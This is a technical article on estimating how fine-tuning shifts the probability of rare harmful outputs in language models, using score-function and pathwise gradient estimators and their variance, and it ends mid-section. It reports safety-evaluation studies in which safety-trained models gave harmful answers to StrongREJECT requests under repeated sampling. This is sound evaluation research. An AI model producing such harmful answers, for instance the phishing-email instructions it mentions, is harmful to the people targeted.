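# Measuring how fine-tuning shifts the probability of rare harmful outputs: gradient estimators and their variance

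## The probability of a rare harmful output and its derivative

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or specialise in a field such as law. Each update slightly changes the model's parameters, which changes the probability of every response the model can give, including harmful ones. After safety training, a model may give a harmful answer to a particular request once in ten thousand tries, or less often. Counting harmful answers before and after fine-tuning can show whether such a small probability has doubled or halved, but only with a very large number of tries.

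Another approach is to use derivative estimators, which estimate how an average responds to a change in the probability distribution behind it, such as how the expected payout of a financial option responds to today's share price. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys three families of estimators that compute such derivatives from random samples: score-function, pathwise and measure-valued. The probability of a harmful output fits the same framework because it is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the output is harmful and 0 when it is not. Accurate estimates are difficult when harmful outputs are rare because nearly all the samples are zeros.

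### Responses, judges and the harmful event

Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, a language model with parameters θ assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y, written π_θ(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of y in turn. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, and generating text at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, samples from that distribution.

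A judge is a procedure, usually another language model, that labels a response harmful or harmless. The harmful event A is the set of responses that the judge labels harmful. Its indicator 1_A(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. For one prompt, the probability of the harmful event is

p(θ; x) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · 1_A(y),

a sum over all possible responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this quantity the query-risk. Nobody can list all the responses, but anyone with access to the model can draw some of them and count the harmful ones, a procedure known as crude Monte Carlo.

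The probability p(θ) is the mean of p(θ; x) over prompts x drawn from a distribution D, so it depends on the prompts as well as the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, so their rates are averages over fairly ordinary use. A benchmark of dangerous requests gives a different average for the same model. The same average can also come from very different distributions of risk across prompts. For example, p(θ) is 0.0001 if every prompt has that probability, and also if one prompt in a thousand has probability 0.1 and the rest have probability zero.

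Published figures do not always make clear which probability they estimate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not disclose enough to calculate the rate across all 1,640 responses.

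### Harmful answers from models that refuse

Angell and colleagues showed most directly that these probabilities are small but not zero. They tested five safety-trained models with open weights on the 313 harmful queries of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse, without using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). One query is a request for instructions on writing a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model answered each query once under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

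| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages are shares of queries, not values of p. A query with p = 0.0001 has about a 63% chance, 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The right-hand column therefore gives roughly the share of queries with p around 0.0001 or higher. The order of the models can also depend on the number of samples. For example, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed places after about 1,000 samples per query.

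Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. With 10,000 samples per query, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of safe queries in the right-hand column. Olmo-3-7B had a hit on 17.9% of queries, so an error rate that was the same everywhere could not be much above 0.00002. Errors at that rate could account for much of the Phi-4 and Olmo results, but not for most of the Llama and Qwen results. However, the judge's error rate may well vary with a model's style of refusal.

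The discussion so far concerns only whether harmful answers occur. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model and reweights them to correct for the difference between the two models.

### Four ways to express a change

Suppose fine-tuning moves the parameters from θ₀ to θ₁. Let v be a direction in parameter space, for instance the direction of the next training update, or the whole displacement θ₁ − θ₀. The derivative of p along v is the rate at which p begins to change as the parameters move that way:

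D_v p(θ) = lim [p(θ + εv) − p(θ)] / ε as ε goes to 0.

Dividing the derivative of p along v by p(θ) gives the derivative of log p along v, which is the proportional rate of change. The remaining two quantities compare p at the start and end of training. They are the difference, p(θ₁) − p(θ₀), and the log-ratio shift, log[p(θ₁)/p(θ₀)]. The logarithm is natural, so a doubling is a shift of about 0.69 and a halving is a shift of about −0.69. For a small step of size ε along v, the difference is close to ε times the derivative of p along v, and the log-ratio shift is close to ε times the derivative of log p along v.

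Relative scales usually suit rare events better. Between the deployments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues measured a rise in harassing replies from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000, and in extremist ones from 0.1 to 2.0. The absolute increase was some twenty times larger for harassment, but harassment roughly doubled while extremism rose about eighteenfold, and a safety team would want to know about the rise in extremism. The eighteenfold figure is uncertain because a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is one reply in a million, and the whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Williams and colleagues say that large multiplicative errors concern them more than absolute ones, and they mostly report the larger of two rates divided by the smaller. The logarithm of that factor is the absolute value of the log-ratio shift.

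Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built the same preference into their loss function. They worked with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, where squared error is nearly useless because it treats any two such small numbers as almost equal. Their loss for an estimate q of a true probability p is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of p to q. When p = 0.0001, the loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Squared error reverses the order and penalises the overestimate a hundred times more than the underestimate, which makes it a poor choice if the aim is to avoid being surprised by harm.

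The absolute difference is still important because multiplying it by the number of queries a model answers gives the expected number of extra harmful responses. By that measure, the harassment figures above matter more. Ratios also cause problems when one of the counts is zero, because their logarithm is then not finite. Williams and colleagues keep it finite by adding half an event to every count and one to every sample size, but this correction largely determines the result when the original count is zero or one.

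### Where the parameters enter

Which derivative estimators apply depends on where θ appears in the expression for p. When responses are sampled at random, θ appears in the sampling distribution π_θ, and the event A stays fixed because the judge's verdict on a text does not depend on the model that generated it. The probability of each response is a smooth function of θ, so p, a weighted sum of these probabilities, is also smooth, even though the verdict jumps between 0 and 1. One can therefore differentiate p by differentiating π_θ(y | x) and leaving the indicator unchanged. Mohamed and colleagues classify methods that do this as "derivatives of measure".

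Greedy decoding is different. The response is then a fixed function M_θ(x) of the prompt, and for a single prompt p is either 0 or 1. Values in between arise only when the prompts are random:

p(θ) = P(M_θ(x) ∈ A), with x drawn from D.

Here the sampling distribution D does not depend on θ, but the event does, because changing the model changes which prompts lead to a harmful response. Wu and Hilton studied this case in transformers of one, two and four layers, asking how often random token strings make a particular token the model's top choice. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied it in twelve much larger models. They turn draws from a Gaussian distribution into prompts, decode greedily, and define the event by a threshold on severity, such as the length of a runaway answer. They caution that the resulting probabilities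 are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) describes a calculation that samples X from a distribution with parameters φ and then evaluates a function f_θ(X). Machine-learning texts often present θ as the easy case because, when f_θ is smooth, the gradient with respect to θ is the average of the gradients of f_θ, while the gradient with respect to φ is harder to estimate. For a harmful event, however, the function is an indicator, which is flat except at its jumps. Its derivative is zero at almost every sample, so the average is also zero, whatever the true slope of p.

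Strictly, p(θ) is a step function with slope zero between the steps, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and they switch one by one between harmless and harmful as θ changes. This applies to the method of Eshra and colleagues too, because they round their Gaussian draws to whole tokens before the target model receives them. Any useful derivative therefore has to come from a smooth approximation to p(θ). A simple baseline in Wu and Hilton could provide one. For each prompt, they record the gap between the target token's logit (the model's raw score for a token) and the highest logit. They then treat the gap as normally distributed and calculate the probability that it reaches zero. The mean and spread of the gap change smoothly with θ, so this estimate does too. However, the approximation is rough, and importance sampling gave them better estimates of the probability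 itself.

### The cost of counting

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the experiment and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the estimates from those repetitions scatter around their average. Drawing more samples reduces the variance but not a bias that comes from the method or the judge. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, so a relative error of 0.1 means the estimate is typically off by about 10%.

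For crude Monte Carlo the relative error follows in a few lines. Draw N independent responses and let the estimate be the fraction that are harmful. Each indicator has mean p, so the estimate is unbiased. An indicator equals its own square, so its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p), and the average of N indicators has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

relative error = √[(1 − p)/(Np)] ≈ 1/√(Np).

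Np is the expected number of harmful responses in the sample. Precision therefore depends on the number of harmful responses, regardless of the total number of samples. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful responses, which takes a million samples at p = 0.0001. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% requires 1.96² times as many samples, or about 3.8 million. These figures are for a single prompt and a single model, and comparing two models requires more samples.

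The StrongREJECT experiment used 10,000 samples per query, which gives a relative error of 100% at p = 0.0001. Even when ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, for an estimated probability of 0.001, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

The relative variance per sample measures how hard a probability is to estimate, independent of the sample size N. It is the variance of a one-sample estimate divided by the square of its mean, and dividing it by N gives the squared relative error. For crude Monte Carlo it is (1 − p)/p, which is 9,999 at p = 0.0001 and grows without limit as p shrinks. *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts* (Nakayama and Tuffin, 2023) describes this growth as the primary difficulty of rare-event simulation. Crude Monte Carlo therefore lacks bounded relative error, which a better method would ideally have. With this property,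 the relative error at a fixed sample size stays below some constant however rare the event becomes.

The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased. For large samples, the bias in log p is about minus half the squared relative error. At a relative error of 10% this is −0.005, which is negligible next to the standard deviation of 0.1. At a relative error near 100% the approximation fails, and if a sample contains no harmful response, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The formula also assumes independent samples. When an evaluator draws m responses to each prompt to estimate an average over prompts, responses to the same prompt tend to be correlated. Kaur gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Ten responses per prompt with a correlation of 0.1 nearly double the variance.

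### When no harmful output appears

The count is often zero, so the crude Monte Carlo estimate is also zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Medical researchers met this problem in small trials where no side effects were observed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal warning that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

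A zero count still gives an upper bound. If the true probability is p, the chance of N harmless responses is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this exact limit for trials of new treatments. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the limit is very close to 3/N once N is more than a few dozen. Ten thousand harmless responses therefore show only that p is below about 0.0003, and lowering the bound to 0.0001 takes about 30,000.

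Safety benchmarks are much smaller than that. By Kaur's calculation, a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time, if each prompt gets one response. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, bounds the rate at 0.57%. Kaur still finds such tests adequate for more frequent harms, since 299 clean trials are enough to bound the rate at 1%. These bounds apply only to the prompt distribution that was sampled, and extending them to a different one requires an argument that connects the two.

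Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic at a larger scale. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues get almost the same detection limit, 0.00286%, from about 700,000 conversations because their standard is stricter. They require ten occurrences before they rely on an audit to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once.

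### The threshold example

A case with exact answers makes it possible to compare estimators of the derivative. Let X be normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, and let the harmful event be X > 3.719. Then

p(θ) = 1 − Φ(3.719 − θ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At θ = 0 this is 0.0001. The derivative with respect to θ is the height of the bell curve at the threshold, φ(3.719 − θ), where φ is the standard normal density. At θ = 0 it is about 0.000396, and dividing by p gives a derivative of log p of about 3.96.

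X stands for a language model's response reduced to one number, such as a severity score. The normal distribution stands for the model's distribution over responses, and θ for the distance the parameters have moved along one fine-tuning direction. The threshold of 3.719 corresponds to the judge's cut-off, like the score of 0.75 in the StrongREJECT experiment. The example is much simpler than a real model, which has billions of parameters and produces long strings of tokens, but its p and derivative are known, so the bias and variance of any estimator can be calculated exactly.

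The example also covers both places where θ can enter, the distribution and the event. As stated, θ is in the distribution of X, and the event X > 3.719 is fixed. If we write X = θ + Z, where Z is normal with mean 0, the event becomes Z > 3.719 − θ. Its probability is the same as before for every θ, but θ is now in the event instead of the distribution. The same rewriting works for a language model. If we hold fixed the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, the response is a deterministic function of those numbers and θ.

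Moving θ from 0 to 0.1 gives values for all four measures of change.

| Quantity | Value in the threshold example |
|---|---|
| Derivative of p at θ = 0 | 0.000396 |
| Derivative of log p at θ = 0 | 3.96 |
| Difference, θ from 0 to 0.1 | 0.000048 |
| Log-ratio shift, θ from 0 to 0.1 | 0.391 |

Multiplying the derivative of p by the step of 0.1 gives a predicted difference of 0.0000396, which is 17% too small. The same calculation with log p gives a predicted log-ratio shift of 0.396, which is only about 1% too large because log p is much closer to linear than p over this step.

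The derivative of log p also changes less than the derivative of p as the event becomes rarer. Raising the threshold to 4.753 lowers p to one in a million. The derivative of p falls by a factor of 80, to about 0.000005, while the derivative of log p only rises from 3.96 to 4.95.

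## The score-function estimator

A formula gives the exact derivative of p in the threshold example, but a language model has no such formula, so we have to estimate the derivative from samples. The score-function estimator uses the same samples that crude Monte Carlo uses to estimate p. It keeps the harmful responses and weights each one by how quickly its log-probability changes with the parameters. Simulation researchers often call it the likelihood-ratio method, and reinforcement learning researchers call it REINFORCE.

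### Derivation

For one prompt, p is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · 1_A(y) over all responses y. Responses have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, so the sum has finitely many terms and one can differentiate it term by term:

D_v p = Σ_y D_v π_θ(y | x) · 1_A(y).

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the derivatives of the probabilities are not themselves probabilities. Some are negative, and over all responses they add up to zero. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity, so

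D_v π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) · D_v log π_θ(y | x).

The last factor is the score of the response, S(y). Substituting it gives

D_v p = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · 1_A(y) · S(y) = E[1_A(Y) · S(Y)],

where Y is a random response from the model. The estimator is the matching average over N sampled responses, (1/N) Σ_i 1_A(y_i) · S(y_i). Each term has mean D_v p, so the estimator is unbiased for every N, even N = 1. When the prompts are random too, each sample starts with a draw of x from D. That distribution does not depend on θ, so it adds nothing to the score.

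A model that only chooses between complying and refusing gives a simple check of the score-function estimator. Suppose it complies with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score of complying is 1 − p, and the indicator is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. The average of indicator times score is therefore p(1 − p), which equals dp/dθ.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its score is the sum of the token scores. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and the dot product of that gradient with v is the score. Another way to approximate the score is to compute the log-probability of the same text under θ and under θ + εv, for a small ε, and divide the difference by ε. Harmless responses contribute zero to the estimate whatever their score, so only the harmful ones need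 this calculation, which is about 100 responses in a million at p = 0.0001.

### What the estimator requires

The estimator works with discrete tokens because its derivation never differentiates with respect to the text. The judge's verdict is only a number that multiplies the score, so the judge can be a black box, such as a human reader or another company's model. Computing the score requires the log-probabilities of the model under test at neighbouring parameter values, so that model cannot be a black box.

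Mohamed and colleagues treat continuous variables, where swapping the derivative and the integral requires regularity conditions. For a finite sum, the probabilities only need to be differentiable. They also point out that changing θ must not change which outcomes are possible. Their example is a uniform distribution between 0 and θ. The derivative of its mean is 1/2, but the score-function estimator gives −1/2 on average because the score omits the effect of moving the endpoint.

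Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this problem because the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) gives every token a positive probability. Under top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, a small change in θ can swap one allowed token for another. This can make p jump, and the score does not account for that jump.

### The derivative of log p

The average of 1_A · S is the probability of the event times the average score when the event occurs, E[1_A · S] = p · E[S | A]. Dividing by p gives

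D_v log p = E[S | A].

The derivative of log p is the average score among harmful responses, so a small training step raises log p by the average increase in the log-probabilities of those responses. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) derives the identity for rare events in general. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for language models, with correct answers in place of harmful ones. If p is an average over prompts, the average score is over harmful prompt-response pairs, so the riskiest prompts dominate it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead averages each prompt's log p, which gives a prompt with p = 0.0001 as much weight as one with p = 0.1.

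In the threshold example, the log density of X is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so the score is X − θ, which equals X at θ = 0. The average of X among values above 3.719 is 3.96, which matches the derivative of log p found from the formula.

This suggests estimating the derivative of log p by averaging the scores of the harmful responses alone. Given at least one harmful response, that average is unbiased. It can also be precise. Values of X above 3.719 have a standard deviation of only 0.23, so a single harmful sample estimates the derivative to within about 6%, but finding one takes 10,000 draws on average. When none of the N responses is harmful, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* sets the estimate to zero, which makes the estimator's expected value 1 − (1 − p)^N times the true derivative.

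Dupuis and colleagues give an upper bound on the derivative of log p that holds for every event of a given probability. The bound is the smallest value, over α > 0, of [H(α) − ln p]/α, where H(α) is the logarithm of the average of e^(αS). In the threshold example, H(α) is α²/2 and the bound is √(−2 ln p), or 4.29 at p = 0.0001. The derivative for the event X > 3.719 is 3.96, which is close to the bound. A cruder bound, of the Cramér–Rao type, is 100. For a real model, H is hard to estimate because at the relevant α the average of e^(αS) depends mostly on scores that are about as rare as the event.

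### The variance formula

Write m for the mean score given the event, E[S | A], and q for the mean squared score given the event, E[S² | A]. A one-sample estimate is G = 1_A · S, with mean pm. Since the indicator equals its own square, G² is 1_A · S², with mean pq. The variance of G is therefore pq − p²m², and dividing by the squared mean gives

relative variance per sample = q/(p·m²) − 1.

In the threshold example, q is 1 + 3.719 × 3.96, or 15.72, and m² is 15.67. The relative variance per sample is about 10,030 for the derivative, against 9,999 for p. Estimating the derivative with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 1.003 million samples, only slightly more than the million needed for p.

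The two costs are close for a reason. The mean squared score equals m² + w, where w is the variance of the score among harmful responses, and the formula becomes

relative variance per sample = (1 − p)/p + w/(p·m²).

The term (1 − p)/p is the counting noise, which comes from random variation in the number of harmful responses in a sample. It equals the relative variance of crude Monte Carlo. The term w/(p·m²) is the score noise, which comes from differences between harmful responses. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) proves a split of this kind for a family of estimators used in reinforcement learning, and the formula here is the simplest case. In the threshold example, the counting noise is 9,999 and the score noise is 33. Averaging scores over the harmful responses alone removes the counting noise, which explains why one harmful sample could be so informative.

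Score noise cannot be negative, so this estimator's relative error for the derivative of p is never smaller than crude Monte Carlo's relative error for p. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) states the same limit as a signal-to-noise ratio. For a single sample, the mean divided by the root mean square is at most √p in any direction. At p = 0.0001 the limit is 0.01, and the ratio in the threshold example is 0.00998.

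### Directions that barely affect harm

The score noise has m² in its denominator, so the relative variance becomes very large when the average score given the event is near zero. Suppose each response also has a second number, such as formality of tone, that is unrelated to harm, independent of X, and normal with variance 1. A training step that mostly moves the mean of this number, and moves the mean of X only slightly, could have m = 0.1 and w close to 1. The relative variance per sample is then about a million, and a 10% relative error requires about 100 million samples.

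The absolute error is smaller here because the scores of harmful responses are smaller. The standard deviation of a one-sample estimate, about √(pq), falls from 0.040 to 0.010. With 100 harmful responses, the estimated derivative of log p has a standard error of 0.1. This is precise enough to show that the direction matters far less than one with a derivative of 3.96, but not to determine the sign of its effect. Fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to safety may well produce this situation, and developers often want to know the sign in such cases.

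A small m can also come from cancellation, which is more troublesome. If a training step makes half of the harmful responses more probable and the other half less, with scores of about 4 and −4, then m is near zero while q stays at 16. The total probability of harm hardly changes, but the mix of harmful responses does. In *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators*, Nakayama finds a similar divide in models of machine failure, where some derivatives are about as easy to estimate as the failure probability and others are not.

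### Long responses

The threshold example has one score per response, but the score of a language model's response is a sum of token scores, sometimes thousands of them, and their noise accumulates. Given the text so far, the probabilities of the next token always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0 and the average token score is zero. The scores of two different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, because the later token's score still averages to zero once the earlier token is fixed. This makes the variance of the whole score the sum of the variances of the token scores, which grows in proportion to length if those variances are similar.

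Many of these tokens have no influence on the verdict. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) studies AI agents that take many turns, and calls a turn routine if the agent's choice of action does not affect the distribution of the final reward. It proves that routine turns add nothing to the expected gradient but add variance, which makes the variance of the usual estimators grow linearly with the number of turns. The same reasoning applies to tokens. Once a model has begun to write a dangerous recipe, the choice between "next" and "then" changes the score but not the verdict.

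Suppose the threshold example also includes routine tokens, each independent of X and with a score of variance 1, the same as the score of X. Then m stays at 3.96, and w grows by 1 for each token. Sixteen routine tokens double the relative variance per sample. A thousand raise it to about 650,000, which means the estimator needs about 65 times as many samples as estimating p to the same relative precision. At that length the average over harmful responses is no longer precise either, because nearly all the noise comes from the scores.

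In the simulation literature, Nakayama cites arguments from the 1980s, by Glynn and by Reiman and Weiss, that the estimator's variance grows linearly with the length of an observation. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth in Qwen2.5-7B, using 128 responses to one mathematics question and computing each response's gradient for part of the last layer. The squared distance from the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to response length. The paper's theoretical argument ignores correlations between tokens, which is exact for the score alone but only an approximation once the score is multiplied by the reward.

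Length in tokens is a rough guide to noise, since a token that the model was almost certain to choose adds little. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximate the squared size of a token's gradient from the model's output probabilities. On average, their measure equals 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. An even choice between two tokens scores 0.5, and a choice with odds of 99 to 1 scores about 0.02. A long quotation that the model has memorized may therefore add less noise than one sentence that it makes up.

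If the judge's verdict depends only on the first 200 tokens, the scores of later tokens average zero given that verdict, so dropping them removes some of the noise without biasing the estimator.

### Baselines

The usual way to reduce variance in reinforcement learning is to subtract a constant b, the baseline, from the reward. Here the one-sample estimate becomes (1_A − b) · S. Because the score averages to zero over all responses, subtracting b · S leaves the estimator unbiased for any fixed b.

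To find the best constant, write I for the mean squared score over all responses, harmful or not. The mean square of the new estimate is

E[(1_A − b)² · S²] = pq − 2b·pq + b²·I.

The mean square is smallest at b = pq/I, where it is (pq)²/I below its original value. This is a fractional reduction of pq/I, which is the harmful responses' share of the total squared score. Li and colleagues give the same constant for general rewards and trace it to work from the 1990s and 2000s.

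For a rare event that share is tiny. In the threshold example I = 1, so the best constant is 0.0001 × 15.72 = 0.00157. It removes about 0.16% of the variance, lowering the relative variance per sample from about 10,030 to about 10,015. Subtracting the mean reward p, the common choice, removes only 0.02%. When the threshold is 0 and p is 0.5, the best constant removes 73%. A baseline works by offsetting typical rewards, and when the event is rare the typical reward is already zero. The noise comes from the occasional 1, which a small constant barely changes. With a baseline, harmless responses also contribute to the estimate, so the evaluator has to compute a million scores instead of a hundred.

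Baselines that vary within a response can reduce variance further. Li and colleagues use a different baseline at each token position, and in training on reasoning tasks they match the results of 32 responses per prompt with four. At p = 0.0001, however, four responses are almost always all harmless, so a baseline computed from their rewards is zero.

A critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the text so far, could in principle overcome this limit. It would replace the verdict with the change in predicted risk at each step, so even a harmless response would provide information about how close it came to harm. Pernot and Retault show that a perfect critic also removes the noise from routine turns. If a share ρ of turns matters, the signal-to-noise ratio improves in proportion to 1/√ρ, and their simulations fitted this relationship over a fifty-fold range of ρ. But such a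 critic must predict probabilities well below one in a thousand, and learning them from samples runs into the original rare-event problem. The measure-valued estimator avoids the score, and its variance in the threshold example is about a tenth as large.

### Batches of sixteen

Training runs estimate gradients from far fewer than a million samples. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every reward in a group is the same, the group gives no signal. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N responses has mixed results as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a response passes.

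Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with groups of 16 responses on mathematics problems that it solved about 2% of the time. If every problem had that success rate, 28% of the groups would contain a correct answer. If the probability of a harmful response is p = 0.0001, the chance that a group of 16 contains one is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16% (one group in 625).

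An estimate from such a group is therefore either zero or far too large. In the threshold example, a batch of 16 with one harmful sample gives an estimate of about 3.96/16 = 0.25, which is about 625 times the true derivative of 0.000396. These large estimates offset the zeros, so the average over all batches is correct. Kim and Barke describe the same problem for any rare rewarded response: most batches miss it, and the few that contain it can change the parameters abruptly. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 63,000 batches of 16, all drawn from the same model. A training run changes the model after each batch, so it never collects that many from one model.

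### Small gradients and noisy estimates

A different problem can look the same from inside a training run. The true gradient may be close to zero, so that even a perfect estimate would hardly move the model. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this happens whenever the reward varies little across a model's responses to a prompt. With V for the expected reward, σ for the standard deviation of the reward and L for the response length, their theorem states

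‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3),

where γ is the largest factor by which a small parameter change can move the logits. The bound holds however poor the average reward is. For a reward equal to the harm indicator, V is p and σ is √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.0001, σ is 0.01 and the factor σ^(2/3) is 0.046.

The theorem also covers PPO, another common training method, at the start of each of its iterations. In experiments with GPT-2 and T5, which were small models by 2023 standards, Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low and nearly constant rewards in three of seven datasets, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the rewards on those prompts. A short phase of supervised training on example answers largely fixed the problem. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training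 on all of them.

The 2023 bound is loose for a rare harmful event. The gradient of p is p times the average score vector of the harmful responses, and each token adds at most √2 · γ to the length of that vector. The length of the gradient is therefore at most √2 · L · γ · p, which at p = 0.0001 is nearly 2,000 times smaller than the 2023 bound. The theorem has the advantage of covering any bounded reward, including graded ones.

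Later work has extended it in several directions:

- Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned the bound on the gradient into a bound on training time. The time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this minimum tenfold.
- *DGRO* (2025) covers training on responses from a different model. The variance that matters is then the variance under the model that wrote the responses.
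- Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, treat discrete outcomes and prove that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability of everything except the dominant outcome. When harmless responses dominate, that probability is p.

Arora and colleagues also show the effect of a small gradient in a maze where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to a safe square. Under two standard methods, including GRPO, the agent learned within a few steps to retreat every time and never returned to the harder task. Safety training has the same structure. A penalty on harmful responses changes p less as harm becomes rarer, so it is hard to reduce p from one in ten thousand to zero with the penalty alone.

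The size of the true gradient depends on the model and the reward, while the noise in its estimate depends on the number of samples and the choice of estimator. Razin and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper against confusing the variance of the reward with the variance of gradient estimates. Their time bound assumes exact gradients, so the slowness it describes does not come from noise. A gradient can also be large while its estimates are noisy. With the threshold at 0, p is 0.5, the reward variance is at its maximum, and the derivative is 0.399, about a thousand times larger than in the rare case. With a thousand routine tokens added, the relative variance per sample is still about 3,100.

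A batch with no harmful responses gives a gradient estimate of zero, whether the probability p of a harmful response is exactly zero or just very small. If p is exactly zero, the true gradient is also zero, as *SPEED-RL* (2025) notes for prompts with a pass rate of 0% or 100%. But if p is 0.0001, the derivative of log p may be 3.96.

Rescaling the reward changes the size of the gradient but not the relative error. The gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless responses. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does within each group, would ideally replace p(1 − p) with its square root, the factor that appears in the bound of *Goldilocks RL* (2026). At p = 0.0001 this makes the gradient 100 times larger, and the noise grows by the same factor. Training on log p enlarges the gradient further, and Arora and colleagues prove that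 under mild conditions the gradient of their logarithmic objective does not vanish when failures dominate. But its estimate is still an average over the rare responses, so a batch that contains none gives no estimate. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing from a distribution in which harmful responses are common.

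## The pathwise estimator

The pathwise estimator differentiates the outcome, whereas the score-function estimator differentiates the model's probabilities and not the judge's verdict. It holds the random numbers behind a sample fixed, computes how fast the outcome changes with θ, and multiplies that rate by the slope of the quantity of interest with respect to the outcome. Simulation researchers call this infinitesimal perturbation analysis, which Mohamed and colleagues trace to work by Ho and Cao in 1983. Machine-learning researchers call it the reparameterisation trick. The estimator is usually the first choice for smooth quantities, but it always gives exactly zero for the gradient of a harmful event's probability.

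### Smooth quantities

Suppose we want the derivative of the average severity of a response, not of the probability that it crosses a cut-off. In the threshold example, X = θ + Z, where the distribution of Z does not depend on θ. The average of a smooth function f of X is E[f(θ + Z)]. Since θ now appears only inside f, the derivative can move inside the average:

d/dθ E[f(θ + Z)] = E[f′(θ + Z)].

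The estimator draws N values of Z and averages the slopes. More generally, if a function g turns the noise into the outcome, X = g(Z, θ), the chain rule gives the slope for each sample as f′(X) · ∂g/∂θ. An explicit g is not always necessary. If X has cumulative distribution function F and density p, holding F(X; θ) fixed while θ changes gives ∂X/∂θ = −(∂F/∂θ) / p(X; θ).

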